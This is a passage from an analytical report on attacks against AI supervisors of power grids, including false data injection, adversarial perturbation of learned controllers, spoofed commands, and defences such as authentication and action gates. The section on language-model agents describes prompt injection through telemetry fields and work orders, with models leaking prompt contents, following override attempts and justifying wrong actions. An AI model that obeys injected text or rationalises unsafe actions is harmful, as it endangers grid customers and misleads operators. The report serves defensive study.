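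The second detector does better because these attacks produced unusual states. But the control room sees 40 and 30 MW on the feeders on most afternoons, so comparing those readings with past normal states would reveal nothing wrong.

Some false measurements that drift gradually are easier to detect. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) studied the automatic system that adjusts generators to hold the grid's frequency steady. The modelled attack added a frequency error that grew steadily for ten minutes. Basic rules missed it, but two of the statistical detectors tested found it in 2.0 and 7.6 seconds. The paper also found that a more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

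### What learned detectors can pick up

Many researchers now train machine-learning models to recognise attacks, but a model cannot distinguish false readings from true ones with the same values from those values alone. On an ordinary afternoon, feeder A might carry 40 MW, feeder B 30 MW and the substation 70 MW. If an attacker sends the same three numbers on an afternoon when the system is overloaded, a model that receives only those numbers cannot detect the attack. It can do so only if the attack leaves a trace elsewhere, such as in the sequence of readings, their noise or the messages that carried them.

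Published scores are often high. Saber and colleagues trained a small language model to tell attacks on a transformer's relay from real faults. It detected 97.62% of the attacks and classified no real faults as attacks. A random forest, an older and simpler method that combines many decision trees, detected 95.73% on the same data, so the language model added little. The test was also easy, because the test samples must have closely resembled the training samples. The test set was a fifth of about 50,000 samples from a single set of simulations, in which generator output varied only between 350 and 360 MW and every fault or attack began within the same 0.02-second window.

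Other detectors analyze network traffic. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, short descriptions of messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Without any special training, it classified about 98% of the messages correctly on two public datasets. But the descriptions included only features such as each message's direction, type, length and timing, not the measured value, so even a stronger model could not distinguish a message reporting 40 MW from an otherwise identical one reporting 50 MW.

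Hoque and colleagues tested a traffic-based detector on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that control rooms use to communicate with substations. It found 87–98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11–35% of those that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages. In their 14-bus simulation, they could not detect consistent false data from message headers, message contents or the physical measurements.

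Detectors scored much lower on equipment with more realistic physics. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, used data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory that has no nuclear core but circulates hot liquid sodium, as some reactor designs do. They altered recorded data to imitate 12 attack scenarios at five levels of severity, then ran four kinds of detector on the altered data. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack sample a higher alarm score than a random normal one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

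The best detector, which looks for sudden changes in a signal's behaviour, averaged 0.785, and the worst averaged 0.580. Coordinated attacks on several sites were the easiest to detect, at 0.739. A gradual attack labelled "precision trust decay" was the hardest, at 0.592, which is not much better than guessing. In most scenarios, making the attack more severe hardly affected the scores. Larger falsifications should be easier to detect, so this suggests that the detectors were often responding to something other than the attack.

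The Argonne team also tried a diagnostic program based on conservation laws, which attackers cannot change. The program can explain its alarms, but false readings that obey those laws can still pass. For example, the rule that feeders A and B must add up to the total is a conservation law, and readings of 40, 30 and 70 satisfy it.

### Attacks and networks absent from training

Most detectors have been tested only narrowly. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, found that most studies use one dataset and split it once into training and test samples. None of the studies it surveyed tested a detector on a continuous stream of data, as it would run in a real plant. When researchers tested a detector on a second dataset, it usually performed worse.

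Even the way a dataset is split into training and test data can inflate a score. Hoque and colleagues cut recordings into half-second windows and trained a random forest to recognise five attacks and normal operation. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, with 1 being perfect. The average F1 was 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before splitting them, which meant training and test windows could come from neighbouring moments. It fell to 0.88 when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones.

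Detectors can perform far worse when moved to another site. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) trained detectors on fast messages between substation devices and tested them on data from a different substation environment. The random forest's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Part of the drop may be artificial, because the second dataset lacked some features and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros.

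The clearest tests of how detectors handle unfamiliar attacks come from ordinary computer networks, so they are only indirect evidence about energy telemetry. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) left one family of attacks out of training at a time and tested whether the detectors recognised it. A random forest detected 76% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, and another tree-based method detected 40%. Some results depended almost entirely on chance. For example, one neural network found 88% of an unfamiliar botnet's traffic in one training run and none of it in four others.

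A detector can have a high overall score and still miss every unfamiliar attack. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested detectors on 159 samples from two attack families absent from their training data, and the detectors missed all of them. Their overall F1 score stayed above 0.97 because it weighted each class by size and 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. Attacks on energy systems are also rare, so an operator choosing a detector needs to check how many unfamiliar attacks it found in testing.

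Attackers can also adapt to a detector. In the simulations in *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026), attackers who controlled just 4% of the meters could significantly reduce a neural detector's accuracy.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for detectors tested on network layouts absent from their training. A detector that read the raw measurements reached an F1 of only about 0.5, while one that used residuals stayed near 0.99. It worked because the attacks, which neural networks had generated, left unusually small residuals. Real meters always disagree a little, so feeder readings that added up exactly every four seconds would also look suspicious. An attacker who adds $Hc$ to live readings avoids leaving such small residuals, because the false data keep the meters' natural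 noise.

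## How false inputs become wrong actions

On the hot afternoon in the last example, feeder A carries 50 MW, 5 MW more than its cable can safely take, but the reading in the control room is 40 MW. The false reading has no physical effect until the AI supervisor uses it to choose a set-point. The size of the resulting mistake depends on how the supervisor turns inputs into decisions.

### An optimiser that charges up to a false limit

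The optimiser must keep the load on feeder A plus the battery's charging power at or below 45 MW: $\hat L + b \le 45$. With the true load of 50 MW, $b \le -5$, so the battery must discharge at 5 MW or more to bring the cable back within its limit. With the false reading of 40 MW, $b \le 5$, so the battery may charge at up to 5 MW. If power is cheap that afternoon and the supervisor expects higher prices in the evening, the cheapest plan is to charge as fast as this constraint allows. The supervisor then sends the battery a set-point of 5 MW, and the true flow rises from 50 to 55 MW. The heat produced in a cable grows with the square of the current, so feeder A now produces about 1.5 times as much heat as it would at its limit.

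Every step of that calculation was correct except the input. If an attacker lowers the reading by $\delta$, so that $\hat L = L - \delta$, and the solver charges until $\hat L + b = 45$, then the true flow is

$$L + b = 45 + \delta.$$

When the feeder limit stops the battery from charging faster, the feeder is overloaded by the same amount as the reading was falsified. Low-cost plans often reach a limit, because spare capacity usually has some use. On a day when power is expensive, the solver would discharge the battery anyway, and the false reading might do no harm. The battery's 10 MW rating also limits the damage by capping the true flow at 60 MW, however low the false reading is.

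Prices appear only in the cost that the solver minimises, so a false price cannot push feeder A past 45 MW if the load figure is right. It can still make the owner buy power at the wrong time or leave the battery empty before the evening peak. A load reading that is too high also causes waste. If the true load is 40 MW but the reading is 50 MW, the supervisor will discharge 5 MW unnecessarily.

### A battery that seems fuller than it is

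A supervisor that manages a battery also needs to know how much energy is left in it. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation* (Wu and Rodriguez, 2026) simulates an attack on that charge reading in a military vehicle on silent watch, when the engine is off and everything runs from a 24 kWh battery. The watch lasts 45 minutes and starts with the battery 80% charged. Sensors, radios and other critical equipment draw 10 kW, and climate control and other comforts draw 6 kW, with later increases of 2 and 4 kW. When the charge reading falls to about 65%, the supervisor starts to shed load by cutting power to the comforts. The mission fails if the true charge falls to 20%.

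From minute 10 to minute 40, the attacker added 50 percentage points to the charge reading, which was capped at 100%. The supervisor therefore overestimated the remaining energy and kept the comforts running. The vehicle completed the 45-minute watch without the attack, but with it the mission failed after 42.9 minutes, and the critical equipment received 95.2% of the energy it needed over the full watch.

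Wu and Rodriguez then varied the false offset from 0 to 60 points. Below about 4 points, their detector could not separate the attack from sensor noise, but the vehicle lost less than 2% of its endurance. Between 4 and 45 points, larger offsets delayed load shedding longer. Above 45 points, the reading was still over 65% when the true charge reached 20%, so the rule based on charge never acted in time.

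They approximate the endurance lost in the middle range as

$$\frac{(b_a - b_0)\, P_{\text{shed}}\, E}{\bar P^2},$$

where $b_a$ is the false offset as a fraction of full charge, $b_0$ is the 0.04 below which little happens, $E$ is the battery's capacity, $P_{\text{shed}}$ is the load that the supervisor should have cut and $\bar P$ is the average draw. Suppose the offset exceeds $b_0$ by 0.1, which hides 2.4 kWh. At a draw of 16 kW, shedding starts 9 minutes late. If it would have saved 3 kW, the vehicle wastes 0.45 kWh in that time, enough to run it for about 1.7 minutes.

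The supervisor had a second rule that sheds load when the voltage on the vehicle's main circuit drops towards an unsafe level. The attack did not disable this rule, because the voltage depends on the true charge. In the simulation, the voltage settles at

$$v = 650 - 2P - 35(1-s),$$

where $P$ is the power drawn in kW and $s$ is the true charge as a fraction. At the full 22 kW, the voltage falls below the rule's 590-volt threshold once the true charge is under about 54%, whatever the charge reading shows. The voltage never became unsafe in any of the three main runs, with or without the attack. But the rule's job is to protect the voltage, and it did not save enough energy to finish the watch. An attacker who could also falsify the voltage reading might defeat both rules, a case that Wu and Rodriguez leave for later work.

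The tests included a defence that uses the battery's measured power to calculate its charge separately. It detected the 50-point offset in 5 seconds and started shedding load. The mission still failed, at 44.5 minutes, when the vehicle cut comfort loads by 20%, but cuts of 40% or more let it finish. Cutting all comfort loads completed the mission but scored slightly worse than having no defence (0.056 against 0.053) on a measure that counts unserved critical load ten times as heavily as unserved comfort load.

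The vehicle's supervisor follows simple thresholds and has no learned parts, and its numbers are illustrative. The mechanism should carry over to an AI supervisor running a battery-powered microgrid, because any plan for rationing energy starts from an estimate of how much is available.

### Learned controllers and small changes in what they observe

A reinforcement-learning controller relies on a neural network trained in a simulator, with no explicit 45 MW limit. Its actions tend to keep the feeder safe when the readings resemble those from training. If it received 40, 30 and 70 MW, it would probably charge the battery as the optimiser did, because in training feeder A had spare capacity at those readings.

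Many neural network controllers score every available action and choose the one that scores highest. When two actions score almost equally, a small change in the readings can reverse their order, even if the changed reading has little physical bearing on the choice. An attacker who knows how the scores respond to each reading can search for the changes that do the most damage.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, measured this on a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 20 solar systems. Once an hour, their controller adjusted inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal. The attacker knew the controller's internal parameters and could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, which in per-unit terms is the full width of the allowed range. One attack calculated its false readings in a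 single step, and a stronger one refined them over 20 steps. The table gives the number of voltage violations in 50 simulated days.

| Controller | No attack | Single-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against single-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against refined attacks | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The refined attack caused more violations with smaller changes. It moved 44% of the readings by the maximum amount, compared with 92% for the single-step attack. But the controller's reward, the score that training maximises, fell more under the single-step attack (from −7.1 to −23.3) than under the refined one (to −20.0). An operator who judged robustness by average reward alone would have thought the single-step attack was worse.

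Training on false readings eliminated the violations, and the reward on clean data was slightly better than the ordinary controller's. Part of that improvement may have little to do with attacks, since the ordinary controller already caused 650 violations on true readings. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings made the controller explore more situations during training.

It is difficult to choose how strong the attacks used in training should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that false readings compound, because each wrong action changes the situation the controller faces next. Attacks that are too strong make the task impossible, so the controller learns nothing, while attacks that are too weak add little robustness. Chung and Zhang trained their controller for 1,000 episodes before introducing false readings, and then used them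 only about half the time.

The attacker had to keep each false voltage close to the true one, but the false voltages did not have to be consistent with one another. A state estimator placed before the controller might therefore have rejected some of them. Readings that satisfy the circuit equations are a harder problem for robust training. If a controller receives only the readings 40, 30 and 70 MW on both a safe and a dangerous afternoon, it must respond the same way both times, just as a detector must. Robust training can keep it from charging the battery in both cases, but then it loses 5 MW of useful charging on every ordinary afternoon.

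Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tries to detect when a learned controller faces unfamiliar conditions. The method trains several copies of the network that predicts how well an action will turn out, and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement generally rose as an attacker refined the false readings, most clearly when the attacker knew the network's parameters. If the attacker could only query the controller, disagreement rose at some hours of the day. When disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. This removes the neural network's erratic responses but doesn't correct the false reading, so an optimiser that receives 40 MW for feeder A will also charge the battery.

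Some attacks do far less damage than those on the voltage controller. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested a learned agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated grid. When one program interfered, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as usual before it failed completely. When a different program interfered, the agent's reward per action rose to more than 120% of normal, which is another reason to doubt that reward measures the harm an operator cares about.

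*Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) simulated a building whose heating and cooling system adjusts its power use to follow a signal from the grid. The false sensor values made the building's power use miss the signal by as much as possible, but were consistent with its thermal behaviour and passed its fault-detection rules. A controller that planned for the worst case cut the error by over 60%. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) extended the idea to learned controllers, which an attacker could mislead to alter the load that buildings place on the grid.

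Comparable tests on data-centre cooling are harder to find. According to *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), even a minor prediction error while a site is cutting its cooling power can immediately break the service levels it has promised its customers. A false temperature or workload reading could cause such an error, though nobody seems to have measured how far off the reading would have to be.

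### Text that a language model may follow

A language-model agent that passes the false 40 MW to a solver gets the same unsafe answer as the optimiser. It can also be attacked without false numbers.

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the operator's request and the data it has looked up as one sequence of text. Training makes the model tend to give some parts more authority than others, but no fixed rule prevents it from acting on an instruction in the data. Much of the free text attached to energy data consists of legitimate instructions to people, such as a work order to isolate a particular line, so a filter that removed every instruction would also remove content the agent needs.

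Many of the people who can write such text cannot operate a breaker. A contractor may fill in a work order, and an outside company may supply the name of a data source. An agent that followed Rafy's tampered work order would open the line using its own valid credentials, so SCADA would receive an authorised request. CAISO's assistant takes in such text from maintenance requests, but people make the final decisions there, so a manipulated request could at worst produce bad advice.

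Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested a related kind of bad advice. They built a simple agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation, and had a language model explain each action to an operator. They tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, all well behind the current generation. Hostile text in the field that names a reading's source could make all three models reveal earlier contents of their prompts, such as assumptions about grid capacity. Attempts to override the models' instructions worked on only some of them. The evidence is thin, with few trials and two summaries of the results that disagree in places, but it does establish that text in a telemetry field can reach a model and change its output.

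In the same experiment, the researchers tested false numbers by adding 600 MW to the demand reading for ten hourly steps. This shifted the agent's own estimate of demand by up to 490 MW. The models wrote 30 explanations during that time and flagged no problem in any of them. At one step, GPT-4o described the agent's response as routine when the reading was 52,780 MW and the true demand was 52,180 MW.

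That result also has an innocent explanation. The agent's average error on true data was already 403 MW, so a 600 MW shift may have been too small for any sensible check to flag, and Raval and colleagues did not run a simple statistical detector for comparison. They also told the models to focus on practical implications and leave out the mathematics. In a separate test, they asked the models to explain actions that moved generation in the wrong direction when the agent's own planner had a better option. The models justified 16 of 20 such actions in two cases and 19 of 20 in the third. The prompt again encouraged this, since the researchers asked only why the agent had chosen the action, not whether it should have.

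In *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2025) compared a language model with a simple detector. They gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, sets of 255 readings from a simulated 118-bus network. In the abnormal sets, they had changed three randomly chosen readings by 15%. The model classified 36.2% of the sets correctly from the raw values, and 71.8% when they first converted each reading into its distance from normal, measured in standard deviations. The simple detector, a rule that raised an alarm at three standard deviations, scored 88.8%. Extra training brought the model to 84.0%, and only a combination with a conventional neural detector beat the rule, at 94.0%.

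These random changes should also be easier to catch than readings an attacker has made consistent. A language model that checks the readings before an agent acts is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. A human who approves actions based on the model's explanation adds less protection than it seems, because the explanation depends on the same telemetry as the action.

### False data that outlast the attack

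The wrong set-point on feeder A lasts until the next correct reading arrives. If the false readings also enter a forecast, their effect can last for days. Suppose the supervisor forecasts each afternoon's load by taking 80% of the previous forecast and 20% of the latest reading. The true load is 50 MW every afternoon, and the forecast starts at 50 MW. If an attacker lowers the afternoon readings by 10 MW for five days, the forecast falls to 43.3 MW. A plan made from that forecast for the next day will allow the battery to charge at 1.7 MW when it should discharge at 5 MW. After five more days of true readings, the forecast is still 2.2 MW too low.

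The supervisor could correct the plan on the day by checking a live reading. But the poisoned forecast also makes false readings harder to notice, because a reading of 40 MW looks much less suspicious beside a forecast of 43.3 MW than beside one of 50 MW. Accuracy statistics may not help either, because engineers who score the forecast against incoming readings will see the two converge while the attack continues.

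Retraining can prolong the error. A model trained on a year of data that includes a week of false readings keeps learning from them until somebody finds and removes them. A detector trained on the same data may learn to treat low readings on hot afternoons as normal.

Rashid, Gurung and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure*, describe how a poisoned forecast could reach an electricity market. In their hypothetical scenario, which they did not test, a compromised substation device falsely reports that the grid's frequency has dropped by 0.6 Hz. The false data make a forecast underestimate demand, and an AI agent relying on that forecast bids $9,000 per MWh when the market price is $42. It is unclear why the false reading would lower the demand forecast, since low frequency normally means that demand exceeds generation.

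Rashid and colleagues propose checking data against physical laws before any model trains on them. In their scenario, a real frequency drop of 0.6 Hz would have required a sudden 800 MW change in load, and reference sensors elsewhere show a deviation of less than 0.05 Hz, so the system rejects the data. They would also try each new model on 5–10% of live telemetry and withdraw it if its outputs drift or break physical limits. A forecast that is 7 MW too low on hot afternoons breaks no physical limit, so this trial would catch it only if the drift were noticed.

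The supervisor's own actions can make false data look more credible. When the battery on feeder A starts charging at 5 MW, the true flows become 55 MW on the feeder and 85 MW at the substation. The attacker is still subtracting 10 MW from both, so the feeder reading rises from 40 to 45 MW and the substation reading from 70 to 75 MW, as the supervisor predicted. Its network model therefore appears accurate, and the feeder appears to be at its limit but not over it. A replay of old readings would not have shown this rise.

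A controller that keeps learning on the live grid can learn to repeat the mistake. In Chung and Zhang's simulator, the reward came from the true voltages even when the controller saw false ones, so it could learn that its actions had been bad. On a real feeder, software has to calculate the reward from telemetry. If that telemetry is falsified to hide an overload, the software would record a profitable hour of charging with no overload, and the controller would become more likely to charge on the next hot afternoon.

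If the cable's relay still measures the true current, it will eventually interrupt the loop by disconnecting feeder A, which cuts off the customers on it. The control room's log will show a load of 45 MW when the relay tripped, which the cable is supposed to carry safely. An engineer who trusts that log could conclude that the relay is too sensitive and raise its setting.

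## Spoofed commands and altered settings, and how to check them

An attacker can also overload feeder A with a forged command, without falsifying its meter. On the hot afternoon, when the cable already carries 50 MW, a command to charge the battery at 5 MW raises the load to 55 MW, as the false reading did.

### Proving where a command came from

The battery's controller can reject a forged command if genuine ones carry proof of their origin. The usual proof is a *message authentication code*. The control room and the controller share a secret key $K$, and for each message $m$ the control room computes a short tag

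$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(m),$$

where HMAC is a standard function that scrambles the key and the message together. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Changing "discharge" to "charge" changes the tag unpredictably, and an attacker without $K$ cannot compute the new one.

A *digital signature* does the same job with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This suits firmware updates because thousands of devices can check the manufacturer's signature without storing a key that a thief could use to forge it.

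A valid tag does not show that a message is new. Suppose the supervisor told the battery to charge at 5 MW last night, when the feeder was quiet. An attacker who recorded that message can send it again on the hot afternoon, and the tag will still match. To prevent this, the sender has to include something in the authenticated text that changes with every message. If it is a sequence number, the controller stores the last one it accepted, say 812, and rejects any message whose number is not higher. If it is a timestamp, the controller rejects messages that are too old, but an attacker who can set the controller's clock back to last night can make the old command look current.

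The main international standards for protecting these messages are the IEC 62351 series, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to the IEC, the series covers protocols including those that control rooms use to reach substations and those that devices use inside them. For messages inside a substation, IEC (2020) includes procedures against replayed messages and recommendations for keeping clocks trustworthy.

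DNP3, a protocol that utilities widely use to control remote equipment, has its own authentication scheme. Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, in *Secure Authentication in the Grid*, describe how its fifth version handles a command:

1. The control room sends the command.
2. The device replies with a challenge, which contains fresh random data and a new sequence number.
3. The control room returns a tag computed from both the challenge and the command.
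4. The device checks the tag and carries out the command only if it is correct.

An attacker cannot reuse a recorded tag later because the device will have issued a different challenge. After the first exchange, the control room can use a faster mode that puts the command, the next sequence number and the tag in one message. The keys for these tags expire after about 15 minutes or 1,000 messages, so a stolen key is useful only briefly.

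Cremers and his co-authors modelled the scheme in software that searches for possible attacks. In the model, an attacker could read, block, alter and insert any message on the network. They proved that a device accepts a command only if someone with the right key sent it, and accepts it only once. The proof applies to devices that implement the standard correctly, but the standard did not clearly require devices to check that sequence numbers always increase. If a manufacturer leaves that check out, an attacker can replay commands sent in the faster mode.

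IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2023) replaces the challenge and reply with a simpler exchange of authenticated messages and adds optional encryption. The standard takes effect only if the committees in charge of DNP3 and the related protocols choose to adopt it. The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* lists a sixth version of DNP3's own scheme among the group's recent and current work.

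These schemes identify the control station but not the person or program using it. DNP3 once had a feature for identifying individual users. According to *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019), the control station had to hold every user's key, so it could impersonate any of them without their knowledge. The committee made the feature obsolete in the fifth version and dropped it from the sixth. A battery can therefore confirm that a command came from the control room, but not whether an operator, the AI supervisor or an intruder at the operator's screen issued it. In Ukraine in 2015, the intruders worked through the companies' own control software, which would have attached valid tags to their commands.

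### Equipment that cannot authenticate

Many devices in service use none of these protections. In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, CISA said secure versions of industrial protocols had been available for over two decades. The IEC standard describes some technical obstacles. Old field devices have slow processors and communicate over narrow radio or dial-up links. Some of their protocols have poor sequence numbers or none, and utilities go a long time between upgrades.

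Operators in energy and four other sectors told CISA in interviews that cost was a primary barrier to adopting secure protocols, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did. Operators also worried about delay, because some protection messages in a substation must arrive within 3 milliseconds and a slow processor might not sign them in time. A utility can stop forged commands by authenticating messages while leaving their contents readable, but many operators assumed that securing messages means encrypting them, which would make faults harder to trace.

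A utility can also put a gateway in front of old devices to check messages for them. This costs less than replacing the devices, but an intruder who gains access to the wiring between the gateway and the battery can still send the battery any command.

Certificates, which tie a public key to a particular device, cause a different problem because they expire. Operators told CISA they feared that an expired certificate would block a critical safety message. A January 2025 buyers' guide on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet-crime centre, recommends products that give an obvious warning when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue. However, this may let an attacker keep using an old stolen key.

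The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security rules for the North American grid, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. A federal regulator, FERC, supervises NERC. The standards cover equipment whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They exclude process sensors, the devices that turn pressure, temperature or current into a signal, because these sensors use simple protocols whose messages carry no network address. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant who has long campaigned on the issue, argues in Control Global's *FERC and NERC discussions to include process sensors* (2025) that this exclusion is wrong. He says the sensors also have no authentication.

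According to one account of a March 2025 workshop, NERC said that a sensor would count as a cyber asset if its data could change a dispatcher's decision within 15 minutes, and FERC replied that every sensor would matter. Those remarks did not change the rules.

In Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* (2025), Weiss describes a Florida power plant where one sensor fed wrong data to the turbine controls. The plant's output swung by 200 MW, and power swings of 50 MW appeared as far away as New England. The plant was too small for the CIP standards to cover, and its sensor used one of the exempt protocols. The case is good evidence that one bad sensor can have distant effects, but weak evidence that authentication would help. Nobody identified an attack, and the wrong readings came from the sensor itself, so an authentication code would have marked them as genuine.

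### Judging a command against conditions on the grid

An intruder with a stolen credential can send commands that pass every check of origin and freshness. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, tested a way to catch some of these commands by comparing each one with what operators had done under similar conditions.

In sunny regions, the wholesale price of electricity sometimes goes negative around midday, and operators then order solar plants to cut their output. The same order wastes power that could be sold when the price is positive and voltages are normal. Yet the order breaks no physical limit, and both its sender and its value are familiar.

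For each command, Blakely's software collects ten numbers: five voltages on the local grid, two that encode the hour, and one each for the price, total demand and sunlight. It then finds the 25 past commands to the same type of device whose ten numbers were most similar, and calculates

$$s = \left|\frac{v}{c} - \operatorname{median}_j \frac{v_j}{c_j}\right|.$$

Here $v$ is the new set-point, $c$ is the largest value in that device's history, and $v_j$ and $c_j$ are the same quantities for the 25 past commands. If operators usually left solar plants at full output in such conditions, the median is 1. An order limiting a 10 MW plant to 2 MW then scores 0.8, and one limiting it to 9 MW scores 0.1. The software refuses commands that score above a threshold, which Blakely set so that about 1% of legitimate commands would be refused.

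Blakely tested the method on two simulated local grids, using 2024 data on prices, demand and sunlight from California. Each run had 30 simulated days of normal operation, then nine attacks in random order. For comparison, a static check trained on the same history refused a command if the sender did not usually control that device or the value was outside its normal range. The table gives the share of commands each check refused in six of the tests.

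| Commands | Static check | Context check |
|---|---|---|
| Insider sets the DERs in one area to zero in a burst | 0% | 91.7% |
| Attacker sets the DERs in one area to zero and holds them there | 0% | 64.4% |
| Attacker cuts the output of DERs with the same vulnerable firmware | 0% | 56.2% |
| Attacker cuts solar output while the price is positive | 0% | 3.9% |
| Attacker opens breakers with a stolen credential | 88.2% | 0% |
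| Legitimate commands | 16.26% | 1.28% |

The static check missed every attack that sent familiar values from the expected device. The context check does not model breakers, so it missed nearly all the breaker commands. Together they refused 90.4% of all attack commands, but also 16.83% of legitimate ones. At the simulated control system's pace of about eight set-points an hour, the combination would wrongly refuse about 32 commands a day, compared with two or three for the context check alone. Blakely doubts that utilities could accept even a 1% rate of wrong refusals without further adjustment.

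The 3.9% partly reflects the set-points used in the test. Each of the ten runs repeated one randomly chosen set-point, and most were mild cuts. Blakely therefore replayed thousands of recorded moments with set-points from the full range that operators use. The context check refused 47.3% of the badly timed cuts on the smaller grid and 50.5% on the larger one. A version that checked only the value refused 18.5% and 16.0%. Checking the conditions clearly helps, but mild cuts still pass, and an attacker could order them at many plants.

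The tests probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated operators followed fixed rules and reduced solar output often, in about 40% of set-points, so they were easier to predict than real staff. On the larger grid, about a quarter of the attack commands to DERs and voltage regulators went to devices with no voltage reading nearby, and the check let all of them through. The check would also rate a newly installed AI supervisor's commands as suspicious if it ran the batteries better than anyone had before, because the history would contain few similar decisions.

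### Calculating what a command would do

A command to charge a battery at 5 MW can match years of past practice and still overload a cable. An *action gate* is a check outside the AI supervisor that approves or rejects each proposed action before it is carried out. Rafy designed TwinGridShield as an action gate for language-model agents. It uses a network model, a computed copy of the grid, to predict the result of each action.

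The agent can propose only four things: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load or do nothing. The gate first checks that the proposal names real equipment and permissible numbers. It then applies the action to the network model and calculates the new power flows. If $x$ is the current state estimate, $a$ the proposed action and $\hat f$ the model's prediction, the gate releases the command only when

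$$\hat f(x, a) \in S,$$

where $S$ is the set of states in which the grid stays connected and every line, generator and load cut is within its limit. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the broken limits and refers the decision to a human or a separate controller.

A similar gate for the battery on feeder A would add the proposed 5 MW to the true flow of 50 MW and reject the proposal because the total of 55 MW exceeds 45 MW. This check doesn't depend on why the agent made the proposal, so it works equally well against a tampered work order and an honest mistake.

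Rafy tested the gate on a simulated 14-bus network. A random program, rather than a language model, produced the proposals, and 421 were unsafe in 500 trials. A check on the format of the commands let all 421 through, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none of them and made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond.

Rafy decided which proposals counted as unsafe using the same network model, data and limits that the gate used to make its decisions, so only a programming error could have made their results differ. The zero therefore confirms that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges, but the test could not show whether that rule would keep a real grid safe.

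In a second experiment, the simulated grid differed from the gate's model. When the true load at each bus differed randomly from the gate's figure by up to 20%, the gate released 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the true rating of every line was 20% lower than the recorded one, it released 30.09%. Even with a 5% error in the ratings, it released 10.24%.

Wrong ratings did more damage because they all erred in the same direction, while the random load errors partly cancelled out. If feeder A's cable could safely carry only 36 MW but the gate's records listed 45 MW, the gate would approve flows up to 45 MW, a 25% overload. An attacker would not choose load errors at random, so the 5.63% probably understates what deliberate falsification of the same size could do.

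TwinGridShield also considers only one action at a time and the steady flows that follow it, so it can miss damage that depends on timing. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 2.25 MW diesel generator by opening and closing its breaker out of step with the grid. A steady-flow calculation could approve the breaker in either position, because the damage came from closing it at the wrong moment. Relays that block a breaker from closing until both sides are in step protect against this.

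The gate and the context check catch different mistakes. Cutting a solar plant's output when the electricity price is positive breaks no limit, so the gate would approve it. The context check might approve a dangerous battery charge if operators often charge at that hour. An attacker who can reach the battery directly can bypass both checks unless the battery accepts only commands that carry the gate's authentication code.

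### Commands to many devices at once

Equipment vendors and aggregators send commands to large numbers of distributed energy resources through shared cloud services, so an attacker with one stolen credential can affect many sites. In 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in solar equipment from three large manufacturers. The number of vulnerabilities does not measure how much power an attacker could control.

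Estimates of how many battery units an attacker would need to cause a major blackout vary widely. In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, Rafael Narezzi, chief executive of the London firm Centrii, puts the number at about 1,500 in Texas (5.4% of the fleet) or 400 in Great Britain (about 29%). These figures come from one firm's modelling.

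In the same research, Centrii estimates that 11 to 21 units of 2 MW each, or at most 42 MW in total, could destabilise a regional grid, but does not reconcile this with the larger numbers. Britain's grid can lose 1,320 MW suddenly and stay within its legal frequency limits, so the smaller estimate probably applies only to a much smaller network. Centrii also puts the probability of a major attack by 2031 at 92.1%, but this depends heavily on the compromise rates it assumed.

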